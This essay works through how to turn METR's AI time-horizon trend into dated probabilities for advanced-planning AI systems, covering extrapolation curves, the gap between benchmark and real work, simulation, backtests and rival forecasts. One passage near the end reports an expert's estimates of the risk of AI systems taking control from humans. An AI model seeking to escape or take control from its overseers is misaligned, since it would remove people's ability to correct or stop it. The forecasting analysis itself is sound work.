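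Applying any of these gaps to long projects is an extrapolation, because OpenAI's published groups only cover tasks of up to eight hours. Nobody has comparable records for projects that last months, which other people and changing circumstances have more time to disrupt.

### Telling a fixed gap from a widening one

OpenAI could settle much of the question by keeping a fixed sample of its researchers' tasks and running each new model on it, which would remove the effect of changes in what people delegate. Suppose the slope stays at its October value. If the gap is fixed and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks should rise from 35% to about 71% by October 2027. If the horizon on real work doubles every five months instead, success should reach only about 62%. A sample of 50 tasks would be too small to distinguish these outcomes reliably, because the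 standard error would be nearly seven points. With 1,000 tasks, it would fall to 1.5 points.

The company would also need to publish success rates for tasks short enough that agents complete 80% of them, so that the 80% horizon no longer depends on extrapolation. Measuring the difference in units would require another experiment, in which experienced AI company staff attempt some of METR's tasks and METR's contractors attempt some of the company's. If the staff were ten times faster than the contractors, most of Naam's gap would come from measuring task length in different people's hours.

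## Combining the parts into a probability for each date

In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ask whether companies will use coding agents to build software that they now buy. They split the argument into steps that can fail separately, from what agents can do to whether customers switch. They extend METR's trend for the first step only, and call the result "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching". A forecast of advanced-planning systems has the same structure. The trend gives a probability that the horizon crosses a threshold by some date, and the forecaster has to supply probabilities for the other steps.

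### The formula

Suppose a forecaster considers several curves and gives curve i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. For a date T, the dated probability is

P(exists by T) = Σ wᵢ × [Cᵢ(T) × s + (1 − Cᵢ(T)) × r(T)]

Cᵢ(T) is the probability that the horizon has crossed the threshold by T if curve i is right, and s is the probability that a system past the threshold is an advanced-planning system. The last term, r(T), is the probability that such a system exists by T even though the horizon has not crossed the threshold.

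The benchmark-to-work gap enters through C. If the threshold refers to real work, the number of doublings still to come is

n = log2(threshold × gap / current horizon)

### Crossing probabilities on a steady exponential

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. The current 50% horizon is 40 hours, dated to the start of September 2026 rather than METR's November publication because the trend follows release dates. The doubling time is lognormal with a median of 4.5 months and a standard deviation of 0.35 on the natural-log scale, which gives a 90% range of 2.5 to 8 months. The median is a little longer than the recent doubling time because the thresholds are many doublings away and a burst of fast growth may not last that long.

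A spread of 0.35 is close to the one implied by Cotra's forecast for 2026, which she soon found too conservative. When she made the forecast, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours, which were 1.6 and 3 doublings away. If all her uncertainty was about the pace, the implied standard deviation is 0.38.

On an exponential curve, n doublings take n times the doubling time. The horizon therefore crosses within t months if the doubling time is below t/n, and the probability of that is

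C = Φ(ln(t / 4.5n) / 0.35)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For 2,000 hours, n is 5.64, so the central crossing time is 4.5 × 5.64 = 25.4 months. The end of 2028 is 28 months away. The logarithm of 28/25.4 is 0.098, dividing by 0.35 gives 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is 61%.

| Threshold at 50% success | Doublings to go | Central crossing date | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
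|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 2.06 | June 2027 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2,000 hours | 5.64 | October 2028 | 61% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2,000 hours, tenfold gap | 8.97 | January 2030 | 15% | 77% | over 99% |
| 2,000 hours, 33-fold gap | 10.7 | September 2030 | 6% | 59% | 99% |

The rest of the example uses the tenfold gap, partly because of an experiment in which Kwa and colleagues had different people fix issues in METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A threshold stated in an experienced employee's hours therefore needs a factor of about ten just to convert it to contractor hours. The same researchers found that performance improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, which is some support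 for keeping the gap fixed.

The near-certainty in the 2035 column is suspect because it comes entirely from assuming that the trend will continue until then. At 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon at the end of 2035 would be over a billion hours, or about 600,000 working years, and nobody has evidence that the trend can run that far.

### Adding other curves and doubt about the threshold

The formula for C also works for the curve with shrinking doubling times, once n is adjusted. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 8.97 doublings take as long as 6.11 at the starting pace, which moves the central crossing date from January 2030 to December 2028.

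A slowdown changes t instead of n. If the pace halves at the start of 2028, 16 months in, each later month counts as half a month at the old pace, so t becomes 16 + (t − 16)/2. The 28 months to the end of 2028 then count as 22, the 52 months to the end of 2030 as 34, and the 112 months to the end of 2035 as 64.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on LessWrong, attributes much of the recent pace of progress to companies spending a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. The post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share is sizable and has less room to grow. The doubling time reported in November 2026 doesn't show this slowdown yet, but the mechanism is plausible enough to deserve weight.

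The example gives 25% to the curve with shrinking doubling times, 40% to the steady exponential, 25% to the slowdown and 10% to a ceiling below the threshold. The ceiling's weight has to be a judgement because, as METR points out, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling when only the early part of a logistic curve is visible.

For the end of 2030, the four curves give crossing probabilities of 97%, 77%, 31% and zero. The weighted average is

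0.25 × 97% + 0.40 × 77% + 0.25 × 31% + 0.10 × 0% = 63%

The example sets s at 75%, which leaves a one-in-four chance that no horizon on tasks of this kind is enough. Tests on real work give some reason for that doubt. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capability index. This shows that a model can lead a general index and still fall short of an ordinary employee. It does not show that a system past a 2,000-hour threshold would also fail, because these models are far below that threshold.

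The probability of arrival by another route, r, is about 1% for each year since September 2026, or 2%, 4% and 9% for the three dates. The probability for the end of 2030 is then 0.63 × 0.75 + 0.37 × 0.04, or 48%. The next table adds one step at a time.

| Step | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential to 2,000 hours | 61% | 98% | over 99% |
| Add a tenfold gap | 15% | 77% | over 99% |
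| Move 25% to shrinking doublings | 24% | 82% | over 99% |
| Move 25% to a slowdown from 2028 | 21% | 70% | 98% |
| Move 10% to a ceiling | 20% | 63% | 88% |
| Threshold suffices with probability 75% | 15% | 47% | 66% |
| Add arrival by another route | 17% | 48% | 67% |

The gap accounts for most of the fall in the 2028 figure. It has little effect by 2035, when the remaining doubt comes from the ceiling and from s. The last row would be 41%, 64% and 68% with no gap, and 11%, 40% and 65% with a 33-fold gap.

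Keeping s at 75% for every date is a simplification. If a system passes the threshold in 2029 but lacks an ability needed for planning, developers have six years to add it before the end of 2035. Setting s to 85% for that date alone would raise the final probability from 67% to 76%.

### Which inputs matter most

To rank the inputs by their effect on the final probability, a forecaster can set one input at a time to a low and then a high value and recompute the result. For the doubling time, threshold, gap and current horizon, the next table uses the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distributions already discussed. For the shape of the curve, it puts all the weight first on the slowdown and then on shrinking doubling times. Each range starts with the value that makes arrival less likely.

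| Input | Values compared | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7.0 or 2.9 months | 2–49% | 22–68% | 68% for both |
| Shape of the curve | Slowdown or shrinking doublings | 5–40% | 26–73% | 69–75% |
| Threshold | 10,000 or 167 hours | 10–44% | 38–64% | 64–68% |
| Probability that the threshold suffices | 50% or 90% | 12–20% | 33–58% | 45–80% |
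| Benchmark-to-work gap | 33 or 3.3 | 11–25% | 40–56% | 65–68% |
| Current horizon | 15 or 106 hours | 12–24% | 42–56% | 65–68% |

The probability for 2030 depends most on the doubling time and the shape of the curve, and least on the current horizon. This is fortunate, because ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found horizon levels much less certain than past doubling times. But the table's range for the doubling time mostly reflects uncertainty about whether future doubling times will match past ones.

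For 2035, by contrast, focusing only on METR's data is a mistake, because nearly every curve without a ceiling has crossed by then. The main remaining uncertainties are whether a ceiling exists, which would cut the probability to 9%, and whether crossing is enough (s). More horizon measurements can help with the ceiling, but they provide little evidence about s.

The table also exaggerates the importance of the threshold, because it uses the same s for every threshold. s should be lower for 167 hours than for 10,000, since a system that has passed only the lower threshold is less likely to plan like an expert. If s is 50% for the low threshold and 90% for the high one, the probabilities for the end of 2030 are 43% and 45%, so the 26-point difference in the table almost disappears. For the end of 2028, the difference shrinks from 34 points to 18, and the lower threshold still gives the higher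 probability.

### Running it as a simulation

The hand calculation treats only the doubling time as uncertain within each curve. A Monte Carlo simulation varies every input by drawing random values many times and averaging the results.

```
for each date T: total[T] = 0
kept = 0
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw threshold, gap, current horizon and doubling time
    n = log2(threshold × gap / current horizon)
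    if n ≤ 0: skip this draw
    kept = kept + 1
    draw a curve according to its weight
    c = date on which that curve completes n doublings
    for each date T:
        if c ≤ T: total[T] = total[T] + s
        otherwise: total[T] = total[T] + r(T)
for each date T: P(T) = total[T] / kept
```

A draw with n at or below zero means that today's horizon has already passed the threshold. If it is clear that no advanced-planning system exists yet, the simulation should discard that draw. The same update applies whenever the actual horizon passes a candidate threshold and no such system appears. Discarding all of these draws assumes that passing the threshold is sufficient for an advanced-planning system to exist, but this affects few draws here.

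The four draws can use the distributions from the earlier sections:

- a threshold with a median of 1,300 hours and a standard deviation of 2.3 doublings
- a gap with a median of ten and a standard deviation of 1.3 doublings
- a current horizon with a median of 40 hours and a standard deviation of 1.1 doublings
- the lognormal doubling time used above

With independent draws and the same curves, s and r, the probabilities are about 25% for the end of 2028, 51% for 2030 and 66% for 2035. The hand calculation gave 17%, 48% and 67%. About a third of the rise from 17% to 25% for 2028 comes from the lower central threshold. The rest comes from the spread, because some draws combine a low threshold with a small gap, which leaves only a few doublings.

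With 10,000 draws, these results have a standard error of about a third of a percentage point or less. A million draws would make the output look more exact but would not improve the forecast, because the weights and the value of s would still be guesses.

### Errors that share a cause

Drawing each input independently is convenient but often wrong. Whether this matters depends on where the errors come from. Independent draws work well for an error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, because such an error doesn't change the doubling time.

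Other errors affect both the current horizon and the doubling time. ErnestScribbler warns that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which cannot be checked with the public data. The time labels on the long tasks would then be too short for a typical professional. This would make the estimated current horizon too short and the estimated doubling time too long, and both errors would make the forecast too late. Noise in the longest tasks has the opposite effect on both estimates and makes the forecast too early.

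The exponential trend with a tenfold gap gives a 15% probability of a crossing by the end of 2028. Adding an independent error of 1.1 doublings in the current horizon raises this to 16%. If that error were perfectly correlated with the one already in the calculation, the probability would be 22%. Such correlation makes both very early and very late crossings more likely, so a forecaster who ignores it will be too confident.

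Some links work in the other direction. A deliberate slowdown is more likely when progress is fast, which makes the earliest dates less likely. A simulation can include this by drawing the doubling time first, then giving a slowdown a higher probability when that time is short.

Estimates can also agree because they use the same data. Malo and colleagues find that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, close to the 131 days in METR's January table. They used METR's measurements, so the agreement is a check on the arithmetic but gives no reason to narrow the range for the doubling time.

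### Reading a regression band as a forecast

The shaded band around METR's trend line covers only sampling error. For the long-run doubling time, its width corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.09 on the log scale, about a quarter of the 0.35 used here. With the same median of 4.5 months but a standard deviation of 0.09, the exponential trend with a tenfold gap would give a probability of under 0.1% by the end of 2028 and over 99% by the end of 2030. With 0.35, these probabilities are 15% and 77%.

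A single extrapolated date has the same weakness, even when its author acknowledges it. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends both the seven-month pace and the four-month pace seen since 2024, and calls the exercise irresponsible. At the faster pace, the horizon reaches 167 hours by the end of 2027. That date is reasonable, since the illustrative distribution gives it a probability of 94%, but a reader can't tell from the extrapolated line whether the probability is 94% or 50%. The same distribution gives only a 9% probability of reaching 2,000 hours by then.

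### Counting acceleration twice

A forecast can account for AI-assisted research with a shorter doubling time, a doubling time that keeps shrinking, or a break towards faster growth. Using more than one of these for the same evidence counts it more than once and can greatly raise the probability. With exponential growth and a tenfold gap, the probability for the end of 2028 is 15%. Letting the doubling time shrink raises it to 52%. Dividing the doubling time by 1.9 instead, the speed-up that METR measured in Anthropic's capability index, raises it to 79%. Doing both raises it to 97%.

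The evidence does not justify that kind of confidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration but leave open how much came from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations. If growing budgets explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks, whether it continues depends on budgets continuing to grow. In that case, a forecaster who also expects compute growth to slow should not project the acceleration forward unchanged.

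Listing the observations that justify each input helps avoid counting the same evidence twice. If Anthropic's speed-up is listed for two inputs, one of those inputs has to change.

### Letting the threshold drift

Forecasters tend to revise their thresholds as they see what new models can and cannot do. Sometimes they have a good reason, as Kokotajlo did when he cut his required horizon for an automated coder. But a habit of revising in one direction changes the forecast in a way that no single revision reveals. If the forecaster raises the threshold by q doublings each time the horizon doubles, the distance closes more slowly, and the crossing takes

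t = n × D / (1 − q)

If q is one half, the central crossing date for the tenfold gap moves from January 2030 to May 2033. If q is 1, the horizon never crosses the threshold, no matter how fast the horizon grows. A forecaster who keeps lowering the threshold makes the opposite mistake and will announce a crossing that doesn't match the original claim.

A fixed threshold can also become easier or harder to reach because METR changes the tasks it uses to measure horizons. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of how task length relates to difficulty for AI, especially as benchmarks gain longer tasks. If the new long tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests, a 2,000-hour horizon will be easier to reach on the new suite than on the old one.

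A forecaster should therefore record the date and the threshold, including its success rate, its task suite and whose hours it counts. If the threshold later seems wrong, the forecaster should publish the probability under both the old and new thresholds. Changing from 2,000 to 1,000 hours at the same gap moves the central crossing date 4.5 months earlier, and readers need to know that this shift came from a change of definition, not faster progress.

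## Checking the forecast against events and rival forecasts

Nobody can yet score the probabilities in the worked example, 17% by the end of 2028 and 48% by the end of 2030. But forecasters have been extending METR's trend since March 2025, and their record shows the usual size and direction of the errors. Other groups have used other methods to forecast dates for similar systems, and some of their dates are more than twenty years apart.

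### Backtesting the trend

A backtest fits the trend using only models released before a cut-off date, predicts the horizons of later models, and compares the predictions with METR's measurements. The natural unit for the error is doublings:

error = log2(measured horizon / predicted horizon)

A positive error means progress was faster than predicted. Multiplying the error by the old fit's doubling time gives how many months late the forecast was.

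The horizons that Lee lists allow a small test of trend extrapolation. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon doubled every 6.3 months. Extending that pace to February 2026 gives 3.1 hours, but METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The forecast was 1.9 doublings too low, or a year late. If the forecast instead uses data up to August 2025 and the pace between o1 and GPT-5, 3.7 months per doubling, it gives 9.2 hours for February 2026, which is only 0.4 doublings too low.

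Malo and colleagues ran a fuller backtest by fitting a regression to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. All eight later frontier models had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6, or 1.8 doublings. If the line were unbiased and the errors independent, the chance of all eight errors falling on the same side would be one in 128. But a single change of pace in early 2025 would have raised the horizons of all the later models, so the eight errors are closer to one large miss than to eight independent ones.

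They also chose a cut-off just before coding agents arrived in February 2025, already knowing what followed. A fairer test would repeat the exercise at many cut-offs and publish every error. It would also use the horizons that METR had published by each cut-off, because METR has since re-estimated many of them.

The size of the miss helps test the spread of doubling times in the worked example. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time was about 3.4 months instead of 6.3, a difference of 0.63 on the natural-log scale. At the end of 2024, a forecaster using the example's standard deviation of 0.35 would have given a speed-up that large only a 4% probability. This is a reason to widen the spread, although one surprise does not refute it. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the exponential curve's probability of crossing 2,000 hours with a tenfold gap rises from 15% to 23% for the end of 2028 and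 falls from 77% to 69% for the end of 2030.

Malo and colleagues resampled the models 10,000 times for their own forecast and refitted the line each time. The table shows their central crossing dates for two fits, with the 5th to 95th percentile range where they state one.

| Threshold | Fit to models since 2023 | Fit to models since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
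| 167 hours at 50% | September 2027 (April 2027 to February 2028) | November 2028 |
| 167 hours at 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| 2,000 hours at 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

They warn that the ranges reflect only which models are in the fit and leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. METR considers that sample the largest source of error in a single horizon estimate, so the ten-month range for 167 hours is too narrow. The range also ends nine months before the date from the longer fit, so it includes little of the uncertainty about which period to fit.

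GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 with a reported horizon of about a work week, three months before the recent fit's date for that horizon and 14 months before the long fit's date. With a doubling time of 129 days, the recent fit was off by 0.7 of a doubling, which is less than the error in a single measurement. The long fit was off by about two doublings.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Kwa and colleagues' 2025 extrapolation put a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would stay below one month until late 2028, the early end of that range, only if each remaining doubling took at least a year, well above the long-run average of seven months. The forecast will therefore probably prove too late, though events haven't contradicted it yet.

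In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra explains her January median forecast of a 24-hour task horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she added a few in case the faster recent pace was real. Weeks later, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. She dropped the forecast and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

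Part of her reason was that very long projects break down into shorter ones. Agents that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

The reported 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above her original median and 1.3 below her revised guess. A stronger model in December could still bring the result closer to the revised guess, but so far the original forecast, which she withdrew, has been more accurate. The result is at the 80th percentile of that forecast, which doesn't suggest the forecast was bad, since one outcome in five should be at least that high.

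The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported a panel median of 3.4 hours for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026. METR's data already included a model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May. If the best 80% horizon is now about eight hours, the panel's median was too low by 1.2 doublings, but the size of the miss is uncertain because the eight-hour figure is converted from a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

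Forecasters have also misjudged how much the horizon depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such error. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the 50% horizon seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, rather than about four times as long, as forecast. The post estimates that the horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies is only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, a much smaller gap than OpenAI's records suggest. Replacing the tenfold gap in the worked example with a 2.5-fold gap would raise the probability for the end of 2028 from 17% to 28%.

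Most of these forecasts were too slow. AI 2027 was too fast, at least at first. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events and found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75%. A pace multiplier converts into a date as

new date = start date + planned interval / pace

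In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow.

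The average conceals large differences between individual predictions. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5% against a predicted 85%. The grade for the 80% time horizon depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's circulated graph, which contained an error. Forecasters should publish the numbers behind their graphs so that their predictions can be graded fairly later.

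Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction instead of useful work. On the scenario's measure of how much AI speeds up research, progress was only 17% of what it had predicted. The scenario's side replies that AI companies' revenue, another sign of practical value, has since exceeded the prediction. But revenue can grow quickly when AI helps people with short tasks, so it is weak evidence about long plans. The shortfall in research speed-up was more relevant to predicting when an advanced-planning system will arrive, but METR's later study of Anthropic makes that result look out of date.

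### Can so short a trend support near dates?

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 forum essay, argues that people were using METR's graph to justify forecasts of human-level AI before 2030 that it could not support. The trend line had few data points, and extending it gave one-month tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Inventing an important new idea might take a person anywhere from a month to the length of a doctorate, so the essay concluded that the graph pointed to human-level AI between about mid-2030 and 2040. Earlier dates also required AI to speed up its own development, which the trend line could not establish.

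It also objected that the line joined models without extended reasoning, which seemed to have levelled off at a few minutes around 2023, to reasoning models, which accounted for the later growth. Other outside views, meaning forecasts based on general track records instead of on how AI works, suggested even later dates. There was no sign in interest rates that investors expected a transformation, and people had been wrongly predicting human-level AI since the 1960s.

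Commenters replied that it was inconsistent to distrust a line through a dozen points but rely on interest rates, which respond to everything else in the economy. One writer of AI 2027 said the graph had made him slightly more relaxed because its long-run pace was slower than he had feared. In 2026 the essay's author added a note at the top saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

The note does not say which claim was wrong. Human-level AI has not arrived, so the 2030–2040 estimate could still prove correct. But the data points added since 2025 are above the old trend line, and some evidence from inside Anthropic now supports the claim that AI helps with research, which the essay called circular reasoning.

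The trend's short record still matters for distant dates. A crude rule, which assumes that the present is a random moment in a trend's life, gives a trend that has lasted T years a T/(T + t) chance of lasting t more. METR's series had run for about seven and a half years by September 2026, so the rule gives it a 76% chance of lasting to the end of 2028, 64% to the end of 2030 and 45% to the end of 2035. The worked example put 65% on curves without a slowdown or a ceiling, which matches the rule for 2030 but is too high for 2035. A short record is a reason to use a wide distribution, and it doesn't support a confident forecast of a late date.

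### Dated forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went back to 2027, the year in which they all expect a superhuman AI researcher if nobody deliberately slows development by much. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was around 2030, according to thezvi.

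They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The group no longer bases its estimates on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in August that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would be enough to automate coding, and that people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and in November the group tried several such methods.

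Extending the trend in self-reported staff productivity gains puts the superhuman researcher in mid-2028. The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and the trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027. The forecasters' full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

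The February date is the least reliable. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%. Keeping only those futures means forecasting from the tail of a model that had just put a low probability on what happened, and its assumptions have been tested least in the tail. Also requiring the futures to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May gives later dates.

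Paul Christiano, who co-invented the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He made the estimate in an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), where he also said that his most obvious past error was expecting slower progress.

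His other numbers concern a different event, AI systems taking control from humans. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents his lectures, in which he calls the risk of this within three years high and compares it to a coin flip if companies build as fast as they can. He says no quantitative model supports any particular number. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that in September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. The coin flip assumes maximum speed, so his estimate has not necessarily more than tripled. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years.

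Others are more cautious about 2027. Thezvi puts the chance of the superhuman researcher somewhat below 50% for that year, but would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which relies partly on METR's graph, puts the chance of AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The essay treats actual use in those jobs as a separate and probably slower step.

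In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put "weakly general AI", which has to pass a set of tests, at August 2028. They put the first general AI system, which must also assemble a model car, at October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest date, an expert median of 2050 for AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

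| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | As above | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | Development does not slow | About 1/3 within a year |
| Astral Codex Ten | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 50% by 2034 |
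| Metaculus | General AI, including a physical task | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |

### How much the definitions explain

Definitions explain some of these differences well. Metaculus's two dates are four years apart, but much the same forecasters gave both in the same month, so most of the gap must come from the different milestones.

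The AI Futures Project and the panel disagree by more than the 23 years between their forecasts suggests, because their milestones differ and the panel's forecast is conditional. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is a harder milestone than AI that beats strong professionals, yet Lifland and colleagues give it up to a 65% chance before 2028. The panel's median of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Its median forecaster gives that condition an 80% chance, which implies only about a 40% chance of such AI by 2050, so the median without the condition is later than 2050.

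Timing explains a little of the gap between the forecasts. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study of Anthropic, and the evidence since then moved Lifland's median by about three years. If the panel moved as far, 20 years of the gap would remain. Allowing for a deliberate five-year halt, which the AI Futures dates exclude, would reduce that to 15. Waiting for most panellists to agree might account for another year or two. The rest is real disagreement about how quickly AI will improve and how far research skill carries over to other occupations.

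The worked example can be compared with the AI Futures dates in the same way. It gives only a 2% probability of an advanced-planning system by the end of 2027. Two of its assumptions account for most of the difference: the tenfold gap between test tasks and real work, and the doubling time of 4.5 months. The next table changes each one, using the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's capability index to shorten the doubling time.

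| Probability by the end of 2027 | Tenfold gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 4.5 months | 2% | 10% |
| 1.9 times as fast | 22% | 51% |

Neither change alone reaches the 35–65% range, but together they land in the middle of it. A forecaster would have to believe both that Anthropic's speed-up holds for the whole frontier and that test tasks barely overstate real ability to accept a forecast like that of Lifland and colleagues because of the horizon trend. But the speed-up has not shown up in the frontier's doubling time, and OpenAI's records suggest a large gap between test results and real ability. Lifland and colleagues can still be right, because their milestone is about research inside AI companies, where an AI can check much of its own work. In that case, their forecast applies less directly to a system that must carry out long plans elsewhere.

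Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they answer different questions. The November forecasts also aren't independent, since Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their main reason and Christiano cites it as one of two large updates. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high, both forecasts are too early.

### Updating on a new measurement

A new measurement should change the forecast by less than its face value implies, because part of any surprise is measurement error. Suppose METR measures a model released at the start of March 2027 and finds a 50% horizon of 160 hours. The forecast in the worked example was 1.33 doublings over the six months to that date, from 40 hours to about 100. The measured rise is two doublings, which would imply a doubling time of three months if the measurement were exact.

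The probability of each possible doubling time D follows from Bayes' rule:

P(D, given the measurement) ∝ P(D) × P(measurement, given D)

The first factor is the old distribution, with a median of 4.5 months and a standard deviation of 0.35 on the log scale. For the second, suppose the measured number of doublings has a standard deviation of 0.8 around the true number, 6/D. This is a little less than the error in a single horizon because some errors affect both models equally. Multiplying the two factors for each D and rescaling gives a central doubling time of about 4.1 months and a standard deviation of 0.30.

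| | Before | After | Taking the measurement literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Crossing 2,000 hours with a tenfold gap | January 2030 | September 2029 | November 2028 |
| Probability of crossing by end of 2028 | 15% | 19% | — |
| Probability of crossing by end of 2030 | 77% | 88% | — |

These figures are for the exponential curve alone. The central date moves by four months, but taking the measurement literally would move it by 14 months. Cotra's revision in early 2026 was closer to the literal reading. She had evidence besides Opus 4.6, but the horizon that prompted the change was very uncertain.

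More precise measurements should get more weight. If the error were 0.4 doublings instead of 0.8, the same 160-hour measurement would lower the estimated doubling time to about 3.6 months. If METR had changed its test suite between the two models, the error would be larger, and the forecaster should first look for a model measured on both suites. Comparing that model's time horizons on the two suites would show how much of the apparent growth comes from the new tasks.
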